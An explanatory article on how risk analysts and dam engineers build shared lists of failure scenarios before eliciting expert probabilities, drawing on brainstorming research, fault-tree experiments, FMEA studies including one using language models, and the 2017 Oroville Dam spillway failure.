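# Agreeing on What Could Fail Before Estimating How Likely It Is: Shared Failure-Scenario Lists in Expert Elicitation

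## Why experts list failures before they estimate probabilities

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining judgments, often probabilities, from people who know a subject. Analysts use it when nobody can measure what they need to know, or when the measurements are few, doubtful or only loosely related to the question. Regulators have used it to ask engineers how likely particular reactor accidents are, and health researchers have used it to ask toxicologists and doctors whether very fine particles in the air cause illness. The experts in an elicitation form its panel.

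Some analysts ask the expert panel for probabilities straight away. Others first list the ways a failure could happen, let each expert pick the entries that matter most, and compare the picks before asking for probabilities.

Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe the result of an elicitation as a "temporary summary of the limited available knowledge" that can support policy until further research is done. They add that experts cannot make up knowledge that does not yet exist. Morgan (2014), in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

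### Failures too rare to count

Common failures can be forecast by counting them. A bus company with 500 breakdowns a year can forecast next year's figure from its logbook. But suppose a type of machine fails catastrophically once in 10,000 years of operation, and 100 such machines have each run for 25 years. The expected number of failures in those 2,500 machine-years is 0.25. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in N machine-years is e^(−λN), here about 78 percent. If the true rate were ten times lower, that chance would be about 98 percent. An empty record is the most likely outcome in both cases, so an analyst cannot use it to tell a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. It gives only an upper limit on the rate, which is roughly one in 830 at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

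*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of NASA training slides (Boyer, 2017), defines a rare event as one that people have seen seldom or never and that leaves too little data for statistics. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, needed frequencies for pipe breaks in nuclear reactors larger than any that had occurred, so Tregoning, Abramson and Scott (2008) turned to twelve experts on such breaks in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*.

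*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, a degree of belief that can apply even to something that has never happened. To set the scale for probability, Kaplan and Garrick imagine a person drawing one coupon blindfolded from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence that person has that the number will be 632 or less. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow is reporting the same degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick therefore treat a lack of data as a reason to use probability, writing that without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability."

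That holds only where experts know something. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, distinguish randomness in the world, which more data will not remove, from incomplete knowledge, which research or experts can reduce. They set both apart from ignorance, where nobody can describe the relevant outcomes or mechanisms, or give even a plausible range. Listing failures helps reduce ignorance because once somebody has named a mechanism, others can at least begin to form a degree of belief about it.

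### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers fill a table with one row for each failure scenario, meaning a described way in which a failure could come about, from first cause to outcome. If s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does, the risk is the whole set of rows:

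R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row is a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes and kinds. Kaplan and Garrick ask analysts to define the categories so that no event falls into two of them. The NRC's glossary entry *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)* defines risk with the same three questions. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page adds a fourth, about how confident the analysts are in their answers.

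Experts list failures first because each probability they estimate is the probability of a particular scenario. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked him beforehand whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said of course not. He would have been wrong because he hadn't thought of a snake, not because he had miscalculated a probability.

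An expert who gives one overall probability for a failure has therefore also used a list, made up of whatever ways of failing came to mind. A panel can either leave these lists private, in which case they probably differ, or use one list that all its members can see.

### Four steps, with a freezer

A family is going away for two weeks and wonders how likely they are to come home to a freezer full of spoiled food. This has never happened to them, so they have no past cases to count. They ask an electrician, a refrigerator repairer and the neighbor who will feed the cat.

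Every expert on the panel first receives the same list of six failure scenarios: someone leaves the door ajar, a circuit breaker trips, the compressor fails, the street loses power, the plug works loose, and a child turns the dial before leaving.

Next comes selection. Each of the three, working alone, marks the three entries that matter most.

The family then compares the selections. The electrician and the neighbor both marked the door, the breaker and the compressor. The repairer marked the door, the compressor and the street power cut. He had counted food as spoiled once it softened, which might happen during a long evening without power, but the family meant food they would have to throw away. Once he learns this, he drops the power cut, since the street's supply normally comes back within hours, and marks the breaker, which stays off until someone resets it.

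The family asks for numbers only at this point, in a step called quantification. They estimate in how many of 10,000 such absences each scenario would spoil the food. Real panels need many procedures for this step, including protocols for eliciting numbers and rules for combining them.

Practical guides follow a similar order, though few separate the steps as clearly. *Elicitation and Use of Expert Judgment in Performance Assessment* (Bonano, Hora and colleagues, 1989), a guide for the NRC aimed at analysts of nuclear waste repositories, covers ways to identify scenarios, then to screen and select them, and then to break problems into parts. Knol and colleagues warn that in practice the procedure returns to earlier steps.

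Sometimes the family can stop after comparing selections, because agreeing that the door is a worry is reason enough to check it. But a decision about money or safety limits usually needs a numerical estimate of the risk. In a Hoover Institution paper, Paté-Cornell (2025) observes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, such as calling a risk "small" or bigger than another. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan treats such language as inadequate on its own.

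The four steps also don't specify how the experts communicate. They can meet, give private interviews, or use the Delphi method. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) introduced this method to a wide readership. Delphi participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The group's answer is a statistic of the last round, often the median. The method is meant to limit the influence of dominant talkers and the pressure to conform. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports tests at the RAND Corporation in which university students answered about 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. The questions asked for facts with known answers, so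 the result applies to lists of causes only by analogy.

### Three kinds of agreement

"The experts agree" can mean that they accept the same scenarios as possible, that they think the same scenarios matter most, or that they give similar probabilities. Agreeing on what is possible is easy. Nobody on the freezer panel would deny that a plug can work loose, and accepting the entry commits them to nothing. Agreeing on what matters most is harder, because each expert has to leave things out. This is called qualitative agreement, in which experts name the same items, or rank them alike, before anyone compares probabilities.

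Suppose the three now give these figures for spoiled food per 10,000 absences.

| Scenario | Electrician | Repairer | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door left ajar | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Breaker trips | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Compressor dies | 10 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Total | 160 | 3.2 | 160 |

All three selected the same scenarios. The electrician and the repairer also rank them identically, but their totals differ by a factor of 50. The electrician and the neighbor give the same total but disagree about the main cause, so one would buy a door alarm and the other a new freezer. The family would have to compare both rankings and totals to see these disagreements. In their study of reactor pipe breaks, Tregoning and colleagues likewise found that the experts largely agreed on the important causes but gave widely differing frequencies. Even a panel that agrees on scenarios, rankings and totals can still be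 wrong if its members learned from the same incomplete experience.

### Why start with words

Analysts usually defend listing failures first by saying that it gives the panel common definitions, captures more failures, leaves a record of reasons and reveals disagreements early. These claims are plausible but need testing. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) reports that recommendations for almost every choice of elicitation method lack empirical evidence.

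One reason to agree on definitions first is that experts often give terms their own meanings without noticing, as Meyer and Booker (1990) observe in *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a handbook for the NRC. In one reactor study, a panel considered how the failure of a check valve, which lets coolant flow only one way, might cause a loss of coolant. The panel split this into three scenarios: two valves failing independently, one valve failing to reclose, and a random rupture. It also defined "catastrophic leak" by a stated flow rate. Without that definition, two experts could have given probabilities for leaks of different sizes. It is harder to say how much such differences in meaning affect estimates. Knol and colleagues cite shifts of 4 to 15 percent in answers after slight rewording, which is tiny compared with a factor of 50. A term that experts understand in quite different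 ways could shift answers far more, but those figures do not measure that effect.

A shared list can cover more failures than one expert would think of, because several people together know at least as much as any one of them, and a written list can hold more than anyone keeps in mind at once. It may also counter availability bias, the habit of judging by what is recent or easy to recall. But Dalkey also notes that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one member, and whether pooling helps depends on the procedure. A shared list can lead everyone to overlook a failure that one person missed.

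A record of experts' reasons is useful mainly after they have given their estimates. Meyer and Booker argue that an expert's definitions and assumptions often explain their answer. An analyst who has these in writing can update the judgment when new evidence appears, and can avoid averaging answers from experts who interpreted the question differently. Knol and colleagues recommend written reasons for similar purposes, to expose biases and make sense of outliers.

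Knol and colleagues describe an elicitation on genetically modified crops that shows what can go wrong when disagreements are not found early. Short of money, its organizers interviewed the experts one at a time. Each expert ranked the sources of uncertainty twice, once on a scale from 0 to 1 and once by allocating poker chips to show how much they would pay to remove each one. The two rankings should have roughly matched, but often they did not. The experts may have misunderstood the questions or had different motives in the two tasks, but the organizers lacked the means to find out. By contrast, a panel on fine particles met as a group and adjusted the wording together, which its organizers found highly useful.

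Early comparison also carries a risk, because a moderator may press the panel to settle real differences. Meyer and Booker point out that experts have different knowledge and can validly reach different answers. Under the NRC's newer guidance, NUREG-2255, the aim is to represent the "center, body, and range" of technical views. The freezer repairer was right to change his selection, because he had misread the question. If he had marked the power cut because he knew the local grid, he should have kept it.

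Some evidence suggests that careful preparation as a whole helps. Meyer and Booker cite experiments in which people answered more accurately after breaking a problem into parts, though a person can do that without a shared list. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large nuclear-safety study that ran its elicitation twice. Peer reviewers strongly criticized the first attempt, which relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff. For the second, the team trained the experts in probability, helped them break down their judgments, interviewed them individually and documented the results, collecting about 1,000 probability distributions from some 40 people. Reviewers received it much better, but their approval doesn't measure accuracy, and because the team made all these changes at once, it is unclear which of them mattered.

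## How the shared list is made

In a real elicitation, making a shared list like the freezer family's can take days. The people making it gather records, collect candidate scenarios, merge duplicates, write out each remaining scenario in full, decide how finely to divide the scenarios, and add an entry for everything they haven't named.

Dam engineers have documented in unusual detail how they make these lists. They call the process potential failure mode analysis, where a "potential failure mode" is a failure scenario. A main guide is *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2019) by the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many large dams in the western United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US hydropower dams, added the method to its periodic safety inspections with draft guidance (FERC, 2002) and later issued a full guideline (FERC, 2021).

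### Records first

Before anyone suggests how the dam could fail, the Bureau of Reclamation has the team read everything available on its geology, design, construction, floods, earthquakes and past behavior. Several people read the same files, because one may notice what another misses. Construction photographs are often especially useful, and an archive may hold old reports of sinkholes that have been forgotten.

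The team then visits the dam and asks the people who run it where they think it is weak. A 2020 draft of FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* notes that operators who feel out of place among engineers often contribute some of the most important information. They know where daily practice departs from the written procedure.

A team can also use records to rule out a candidate. In one of FERC's examples, a team had listed liquefaction, in which shaking makes loose, wet soil behave like a liquid, as a threat to a dam's foundation. Construction records then showed that the builders had dug out all the soil down to bedrock, so no soil remained that could liquefy.

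### Ways to collect candidates

Open brainstorming is the usual method for dams. People call out ideas, and nobody criticizes the ideas until the session ends. FERC adds some structure by having the team go through each part of the dam under each kind of load, starting with ordinary water pressure, then floods, earthquakes and ice. A session lasts from a few hours to more than a day and can produce over a hundred candidate failure scenarios.

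In the nominal group technique, each person first writes down ideas silently and alone. The group then goes around the table, collecting one idea at a time. Members discuss the ideas afterward, mainly to clarify them, and usually finish by ranking them privately.

Staff can instead prepare a list in advance. Everyone then starts from the same definitions, and the experts can spend their time judging scenarios rather than collecting them. But experts who are given a list may check its entries without looking for others. FERC considers this risk serious enough to ban old lists until brainstorming is over. The team then compares its ideas with earlier reports and with a standard list of common failure mechanisms.

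Chemical engineers often work from guide words. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, they go through a drawing of the plant part by part and apply words such as "no," "less," "more" and "reverse" to what should happen in each part. For the freezer, applying "less" to the power supply suggests a voltage too low to start the compressor, which isn't on the family's list. Guide words make it hard to skip a part of the system, but they don't help anyone notice a part that is missing from the drawing.

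In a premortem, people imagine that the failure has already happened. The family would tell its panel that the two weeks are over and the food has spoiled, and ask each member to write down why. This is meant to make people search harder for causes than they would if asked why the food might spoil.

The evidence for this is indirect. Supporters usually cite experiments on imagined hindsight that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989, but those experiments dealt with how people explain events, and a fuller explanation may still omit the actual cause. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, researchers asked people to imagine themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. They concluded that the time frame affects whether people attribute the outcome to lasting or temporary causes. A premortem might therefore change which kinds of failure reach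 the list without making the list more complete.

### Why groups produce fewer ideas

Psychologists have tested brainstorming far more thoroughly. Alex Osborn, who popularized it, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block compared real groups of four with "nominal groups" of four people who worked alone. The experimenters pooled the ideas from each nominal group, counting repeated ideas once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as the real groups.

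Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, tabulated 22 experiments that compared brainstorming groups with people who worked alone and had their ideas pooled. The pooled individuals did better in 18 of them. The other four, all with two-person groups, showed no difference. Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why groups tended to do worse.

The first experiment tested whether people make less effort in groups because nobody can tell who contributed what. Forty-eight schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Some worked in groups of four, while others worked alone and had their ideas pooled in sets of four. When the boys expected to be assessed individually, the groups averaged 32 ideas and the pooled sets 84. When they expected only a collective assessment, the averages were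 24 and 65. Individual assessment raised output, but a large gap remained. Under individual assessment, the pooled sets also had more ideas that raters judged good (13, compared with 3 for the groups), though the average quality of an idea was about the same.

Fear of criticism was another possible reason that real groups produced fewer ideas than pooled individuals. In the second experiment, 36 students worked alone. Those who believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, or that psychology classes would later watch them on video, averaged about 26 ideas per topic, against 47 for students without an audience. But when Diehl and Stroebe varied this fear in both real and pooled groups in the third experiment, with 64 students, it did not account for the gap. Across all conditions, real groups averaged 41 ideas and pooled individuals 82.

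The fourth experiment tested the effect of having to wait for a turn to speak, which psychologists call production blocking. Sixty students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms and had to stay silent while lights showed that another group member was talking.

| Condition | Average number of ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
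| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Alone, without the lights | 106 |

Students produced about half as many ideas or fewer when they had to wait their turn to speak, even when they couldn't hear each other. Talk filled only 73 percent of the session in the face-to-face groups, so lack of time was not the reason. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in memory while they wait, which keeps them from developing new ones. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later investigated this explanation in *Production blocking and idea generation* by imposing delays on individuals at computer terminals.

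These results favor having experts write alone first, but they don't settle how to make a failure list. The experiments were small; the fourth had only three sets of four people in each condition. The participants were also students giving opinions on public questions, about which they knew similar things. On a dam team, by contrast, the geologist knows the rock and the operator knows which gate sticks. The Bureau of Reclamation reports that discussion between disciplines often reveals weaknesses the team would otherwise miss, a benefit that counting separate ideas can't measure.

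Status may make matters worse on a panel of experts. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, who told the members of some groups that all their colleagues had worked in such groups before. Those groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that these people also thought their own contributions mattered less. For either reason, a junior engineer in a room full of specialists might keep quiet about a real weakness. A few minutes of silent writing before each round of discussion would reduce the problem.

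### Merging and splitting entries

After the ideas are collected, someone has to remove the duplicates. Suppose one member of the freezer panel writes "the power goes off" and another writes "a breaker trips." These entries overlap, but merging them would hide the difference between a short power cut and a breaker that stays off. It is better to remove the overlap by replacing "the power goes off" with "the street loses power."

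Under FERC's guideline, two failures need separate entries if they differ in location, path, or the event that starts them. They also need separate entries if they differ substantially in likelihood, in how engineers would monitor them, in where and how the dam would breach, in consequences, or in what would reduce the risk. The guideline's sample list for Notur Dam has two entries for a leak that erodes the embankment along a spillway wall, because the team judged it negligible at normal water levels but credible during a flood.

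FERC warns against combining failures to save time. When one entry covers several paths, team members lose track of which path they are discussing and bring in facts about the wrong one. FERC allows some merging later if discussion shows that different branches have identical consequences.

Splitting entries can also distort the results when experts later choose from the list. If the family replaced "compressor fails" with separate entries for the motor, the starter and a refrigerant leak, an expert worried about the compressor could use all three choices on it. Another equally worried expert might choose only the motor and appear less worried. The list's makers therefore need to divide every part of the list about equally finely or compare selections by group of related entries.

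### From a label to a scenario

A short label for a failure scenario can mislead even when everyone accepts it. One Bureau of Reclamation example starts with the label "Dam overtopping due to gate failure." Many readers would picture a gate stuck shut. In the full description, a switch fails during a large flood, as it had in 1994, and the dam's only automatic gate opens all the way. The water destroys the access road, so an operator can't reach the controls for the other three gates in time. One open gate can't release enough water, so the reservoir flows over the dam and erodes it. An engineer who pictured a stuck gate might recommend a stronger motor, which would not protect the access road.

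A full description has three parts: what starts the failure, how it progresses step by step, and what finally happens. Another of the bureau's vague entries reads "Piping through the embankment." Piping is erosion in which seeping water carries soil away and leaves a tunnel. The expanded entry runs roughly as follows:

- **Start:** Water seeping through the dam's core begins to wash soil into the layer of gravel beside it.
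- **Progression:** The water carries the soil through the gravel and the outer rockfill. The erosion works backward until a tunnel reaches the gravel on the reservoir side, below the water level. Flow increases, and the upstream face collapses into a sinkhole.
- **Result:** The tunnel grows until the top of the dam falls in. Water pours through the gap and erodes the dam down to its base.

An engineer can now ask whether the gravel would stop the soil, or where an instrument might detect the first leak. Experts can later estimate how likely each step is if the previous one has happened.

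FERC asks the team to assume that every step will occur while it writes a description, and to consider likelihood only after the description is complete. Otherwise someone may dismiss a failure before anyone has worked out how it would happen. If the failure could develop in more than one way, the team describes the most likely one and records the others as separate candidates. Some facilitators keep these on a side list called a "parking lot."

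### Evidence and screening

Next, the team lists evidence that makes each failure more or less likely. For the piping scenario, the Bureau of Reclamation notes that the gravel doesn't meet modern standards for holding back soil. The reservoir has also never been completely full, and most dam failures happen when the water reaches a level for the first time. But a gauge below the dam records only about 10 gallons of seepage a minute, which is probably too little to start erosion.

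The firmness of the core is listed as a factor both for and against failure. Well-compacted soil resists erosion, but once a tunnel has formed, it also keeps the roof from falling in and blocking the flow.

About 90 people live or work in the path of the water. Coarse rock would hide the early seepage, and once the tunnel reached the reservoir, the dam could empty in less than an hour.

Screening removes entries from the list before quantification. FERC has the team put four questions to each candidate, in this order:

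1. Is it physically possible?
2. Would it lead to failure, meaning a harmful release of water or a harmful breakdown of some part of the project?
3. Is it so remote as to be clearly negligible?
4. Is it already happening or about to happen?

A team can still drop a physically possible failure from the list at the third question. One team dismissed a scenario in which heavy rain fell upstream while ice held the spillway gates shut. The land upstream was consistently much colder than the dam, so precipitation there would probably fall as snow when the gates were frozen.

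The sample list for Notur Dam has 50 candidates. The team rates 27 as credible, 15 as clearly negligible and five as mainly financial risks to the owner, and rules out three. The third question involves a probability, because FERC defines "clearly negligible" as less than one chance in a million per year. The team therefore makes rough numerical judgments before quantification officially begins, and a mistake at this stage can remove a scenario before anyone estimates its probability.

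The freezer experts each marked their choices alone, but a dam team screens its list together. Discussion lets someone who knows the site correct a mistake before others adopt it. It also makes the team's agreement weaker evidence, because people may have followed a forceful colleague. FERC warns that some members hide their views for fear of looking ignorant, and that a tired team may agree just to finish. FERC requires the final report to record any disagreement and the reasons for it.

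Under the FERC draft, only a core team screens the candidate scenarios, unless the facilitator approves other people. An operator outside that team could point out a weakness and then have no say in whether it stays on the list.

The quality of the work also varies. In a paper meant for dams of any size, Blackett says that agencies, owners and consultants apply the method very differently. He warns that unclear or missing entries can lead to safety work on the wrong part of a dam.

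### An entry for everything else

Even a careful team won't name every possible failure. A residual category is an entry that covers the rest. On the freezer list, it would read "the food spoils in any other way." Without it, experts may treat the probabilities of the named scenarios as if they added up to the whole risk.

FERC's outcomes for the end of screening include no such entry. They apply only to failures that somebody has named, although the FERC draft acknowledges that being fully comprehensive is difficult.

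The residual category also has to cover the scenarios the team screened out. If each of Notur Dam's 15 negligible entries had a probability just under one in a million per year, their combined probability could be nearly 15 in a million per year. That might still be too small to matter, but the team can only decide this by considering the entries together.

### Lists drafted by language models

Language models can now draft candidates too. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tried this on software that plans radiation treatment for cancer. Experts had already analyzed the software twice, listing 68 possible failures in one version and 290 in a broader study. Team members, each using their own approach, then prompted four language models for more.

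The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier studies had not listed. Three scored above the team's high-risk threshold, and all three involved confusion about who was responsible for checking the software's work. Staff at two South African hospitals found such failures plausible but thought their own procedures made them less likely.

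How many of the 79 were new depends on how finely the list divides failures. The highest-scoring entry was a skipped quality check, and an earlier study had listed "necessary physics QA not performed." Nair and colleagues counted the new entry separately because its cause was different. In the earlier case, staff trusted the automated plan too much, while in the new one they assumed that the software or a colleague had done the check. The study also didn't have the same people search again without a model for comparison, so a third search by humans alone might have found some of these failures too.

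The models were less useful for setting priorities. The models and the experts each scored every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. The models' average product was 110 and the experts' was 36. Their frequency scores were similar, but the models rated failures as much more severe and harder to detect.

*Safety analysis in the era of large language models* compared ChatGPT with human experts on emergency braking in cars and on managing electricity demand. It found that ChatGPT was unreliable, so it might be inadequate without human intervention, but that it could outperform the experts in a carefully designed process. A panel that follows FERC's rule on old lists would brainstorm before looking at a model's draft.

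## What the list leaves out

People who read a list of causes tend to treat it as nearly complete, even when warned that it isn't. A panel that shares a list may therefore take its agreement as a sign that nothing is missing.

### A car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment on this problem that they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. The failure was a car that wouldn't start, delaying a trip by at least a minute. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh labeled "All Other Problems." The students estimated how many of every 100 such delays belonged on each branch.

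Other students received a pruned tree with only three named branches and "All Other Problems." One version left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Omitting a cause from the tree doesn't change how often it leads to delays, so students who saw this version should have added to "All Other Problems" the delays that students with the full tree had put on those three branches.

| Delays per 100 | Full tree | Pruned tree, if students had allowed for the missing branches | Pruned tree, actual estimates |
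|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 53 | 53 | about 84 |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 39 | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | about 16 |

The figure for "All Other Problems" should have grown sixfold, but it only doubled. The students attributed the other 31 or so delays to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. A second study found the same thing, and people with a pruned tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely than people with the full tree did. A missing entry can therefore lower a panel's estimate of the total risk as well as distort each cause's share.

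Slovic and his coauthors repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students had been. They almost certainly knew that ignition systems fail, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

The experimenters attributed the result to availability bias, or "out of sight, out of mind," because nothing on the pruned tree reminded people of the ignition. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may also redefine the remaining branches. Someone who sees no ignition branch could sensibly put a bad spark plug under "other engine problems." That person hasn't forgotten the spark plug, so part of the shift in the table would not be an error. But moving a cause from one branch to another leaves the total unchanged, so this doesn't explain why people with pruned trees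 thought starting failures were less likely overall. They may also have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the important causes.

A panel's organizers would respond differently to each explanation. Reminders help experts who forget, and clearer definitions help experts who are unsure where a cause belongs. If experts trust the list too much, the organizers can tell them who made it and how long that took.

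The experiment also tested the residual category. Every tree had one, every participant had to give it a number, and the instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities." People still gave it far too little, so a panel needs to do more than add a residual category to its list. It could ask each expert to write down several failures that belong in that category before estimating its probability. Where there are records of past failures, the panel could count how many had unlisted causes. The freezer family's repairer might go through his last 40 calls about spoiled food and find that six had causes missing from the family's list. That would suggest giving the residual category about 15 percent of the total, even though nobody can say what the next unlisted cause will be. For a failure that has never happened, the closest substitute is the record of similar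 systems.

### Seeing part of a list

Memory research gives another reason to worry about showing experts a list. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka asked people to study words and then recall them. He gave some of them part of the list as a reminder, and they recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminder. Psychologists call this part-list cueing. It also affects things people have known for years. John Brown reported the same year that people who had just read the names of 25 US states recalled fewer of the other 25.

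One explanation is that the items people have just seen keep coming back to mind and interfere with recalling the others. Another is that the reminders disrupt the order in which a person would normally search. Someone naming states might start in Maine and work down the coast, and an alphabetical list of half the states would interrupt that order. Similarly, an electrician might look for ways a freezer could fail by following the current from the street to the compressor, and lose their place when reading a list that begins with the door.

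These experiments tested recall of things people already knew. An engineer thinking up failures also has to work out how parts could break, and may do that better with examples in view. A panel therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how many failures its members would overlook because they had seen a list.

Having experts list failures privately first avoids the problem and takes little time. The freezer family could have given each expert a blank sheet and ten minutes to fill it before showing anyone the six entries. Working alone also avoids the production blocking that Diehl and Stroebe measured, so private listing has support from two separate lines of research. It can't identify a failure that none of the experts knows about.

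Showing the list and inviting additions is quicker, but experts then search their memories with part of the answer in front of them, as in Slamecka's experiment. An open invitation also relies on people realizing that what they know is relevant. A neighbor who has noticed that the freezer's plug feels warm may not think of this as a "failure scenario," but she would probably mention it if asked whether she had noticed anything odd.

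### How checklists help

Lists also remind people of failures they would have missed. In *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception*, Keil, Li and colleagues (2008) found that software practitioners who had a checklist identified more risks than those without one.

Keil's result is compatible with the car experiment. People who use a checklist get credit for every risk on it, including those they would never have thought of alone. Part-list cueing reduces how many risks people find beyond the list, but a large gain in listed risks can easily hide a small loss in unlisted ones. Seeing both effects would require counting the two separately. This supports FERC's rule of withholding old lists until brainstorming is over, when they can add entries without narrowing the search.

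Finding more risks doesn't guarantee better decisions. The number of risks that people identified with the checklists wasn't significantly correlated with their decisions about the project. Other experiments on software developers found that identifying more risks could make them more optimistic about how much work a project would take and more confident in their estimates.

### Two teams, two lists

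If a method finds most of the possible failures, two competent teams that use it on the same process should produce similar lists. Two hospitals in the same British NHS trust tested this by having separate teams apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In FMEA, a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each step, and scores each failure. Both teams divided the process into the same five steps, from starting the drug to deciding whether to stop it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

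Each team had therefore missed 33 failures that the other had listed. Together they had 83, and the small overlap suggests that there were more to find. Ecologists use a similar comparison to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here the second team listed 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 percent. If it found failures in general at the same rate, its own 50 entries would be 34 percent of the total:

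N ≈ (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

By this estimate, the two teams together missed about 64 failures. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to list the obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Differences between the hospitals, or in how finely the teams divided the failures, would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. The figure of 147 is therefore very rough, and the method can't count failures that nobody would think of. But a panel that has collected private lists can compare them in minutes, and a small overlap is a good reason to keep looking for failures.

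*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the antibiotic lists with outside evidence. Other health professionals pointed out failures that the teams had missed. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often to the trust's incident database.

A team can check its list against an incident database in an afternoon, and here that would have revealed a very large gap. The check works best for common failures, because rare ones may never have produced an incident report. To find those, a team also needs records from other sites and a systematic search through the parts of the system, for example with chemical engineers' guide words.

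### Oroville

In February 2017, a spillway broke apart at California's Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States. Over the previous 13 years, the dam's owner and regulators had held three reviews to list the ways it could fail.

The main spillway is a concrete chute about 3,000 feet long that carries water from the reservoir down to the Feather River. On February 7, water pushed through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted part of the slab. The rock underneath was weak and eroded quickly. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage, then released water at a limited rate while storms kept filling the reservoir. On February 11, water flowed for the first time over the emergency spillway, a long, low concrete wall above an unpaved hillside. The hillside began to erode back toward the wall, and the next day officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave, but the wall held. KQED,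 a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the overflow had peaked at 12,500 cubic feet per second, although the emergency spillway was supposed to handle 350,000.

The Independent Forensic Team (2018) that investigated the incident examined all three reviews, which had used FERC's method. In the first, a one-day review in 2004, 33 participants developed a single failure scenario, about leaking instrument tubes in the dam, and considered four others. None of the five involved the spillways. In 2009, 18 people spent a day updating that work. They expected water from the emergency spillway to tear out trees and brush, but didn't consider that it might cut deep into the hillside.

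The 2014 review was far more thorough. It had 33 participants and lasted about two weeks, and some people considered it the most thorough review of its kind at any US dam until then. The team fully developed 20 scenarios and ruled out another 31.

Both spillway failures that began in 2017 were among the 31. In one entry, the chute lost its concrete lining and the rock beneath it eroded. The team ruled this out because the chute was "in good condition and the underlying rock is very competent" (strong and hard to erode). In the other, water poured over the emergency spillway and wore away the hillside. The team ruled this out too, citing the strength of the rock and the three-quarters of a mile between the river and the wall. The team tabulated evidence for and against each failure, and for both entries it listed no factors that made failure more likely.

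The chute had known problems that could have gone on the list. Its concrete cracked within a month of being placed. Since 1969, people had seen large flows from the drains under the chute whenever it carried water. KQED found records of top-to-bottom repairs in 1977, 1997 and 2009, and crews worked on the chute again in 2013. The forensic team concluded that everyone had come to regard the cracks and drain flows as normal.

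The 2014 list was incomplete. Its entry on hillside erosion described erosion starting at the river during an extreme flood, with more than 10 feet of water going over the wall. In 2017 the erosion started partway up the hill, with 1.6 feet of water going over the wall. More importantly, the team had listed the failure of each spillway separately, with no entry in which damage to the main spillway led operators to hold back water until the emergency spillway overflowed. A list of separate failures can easily leave out combinations like this, because each failure looks less serious alone.

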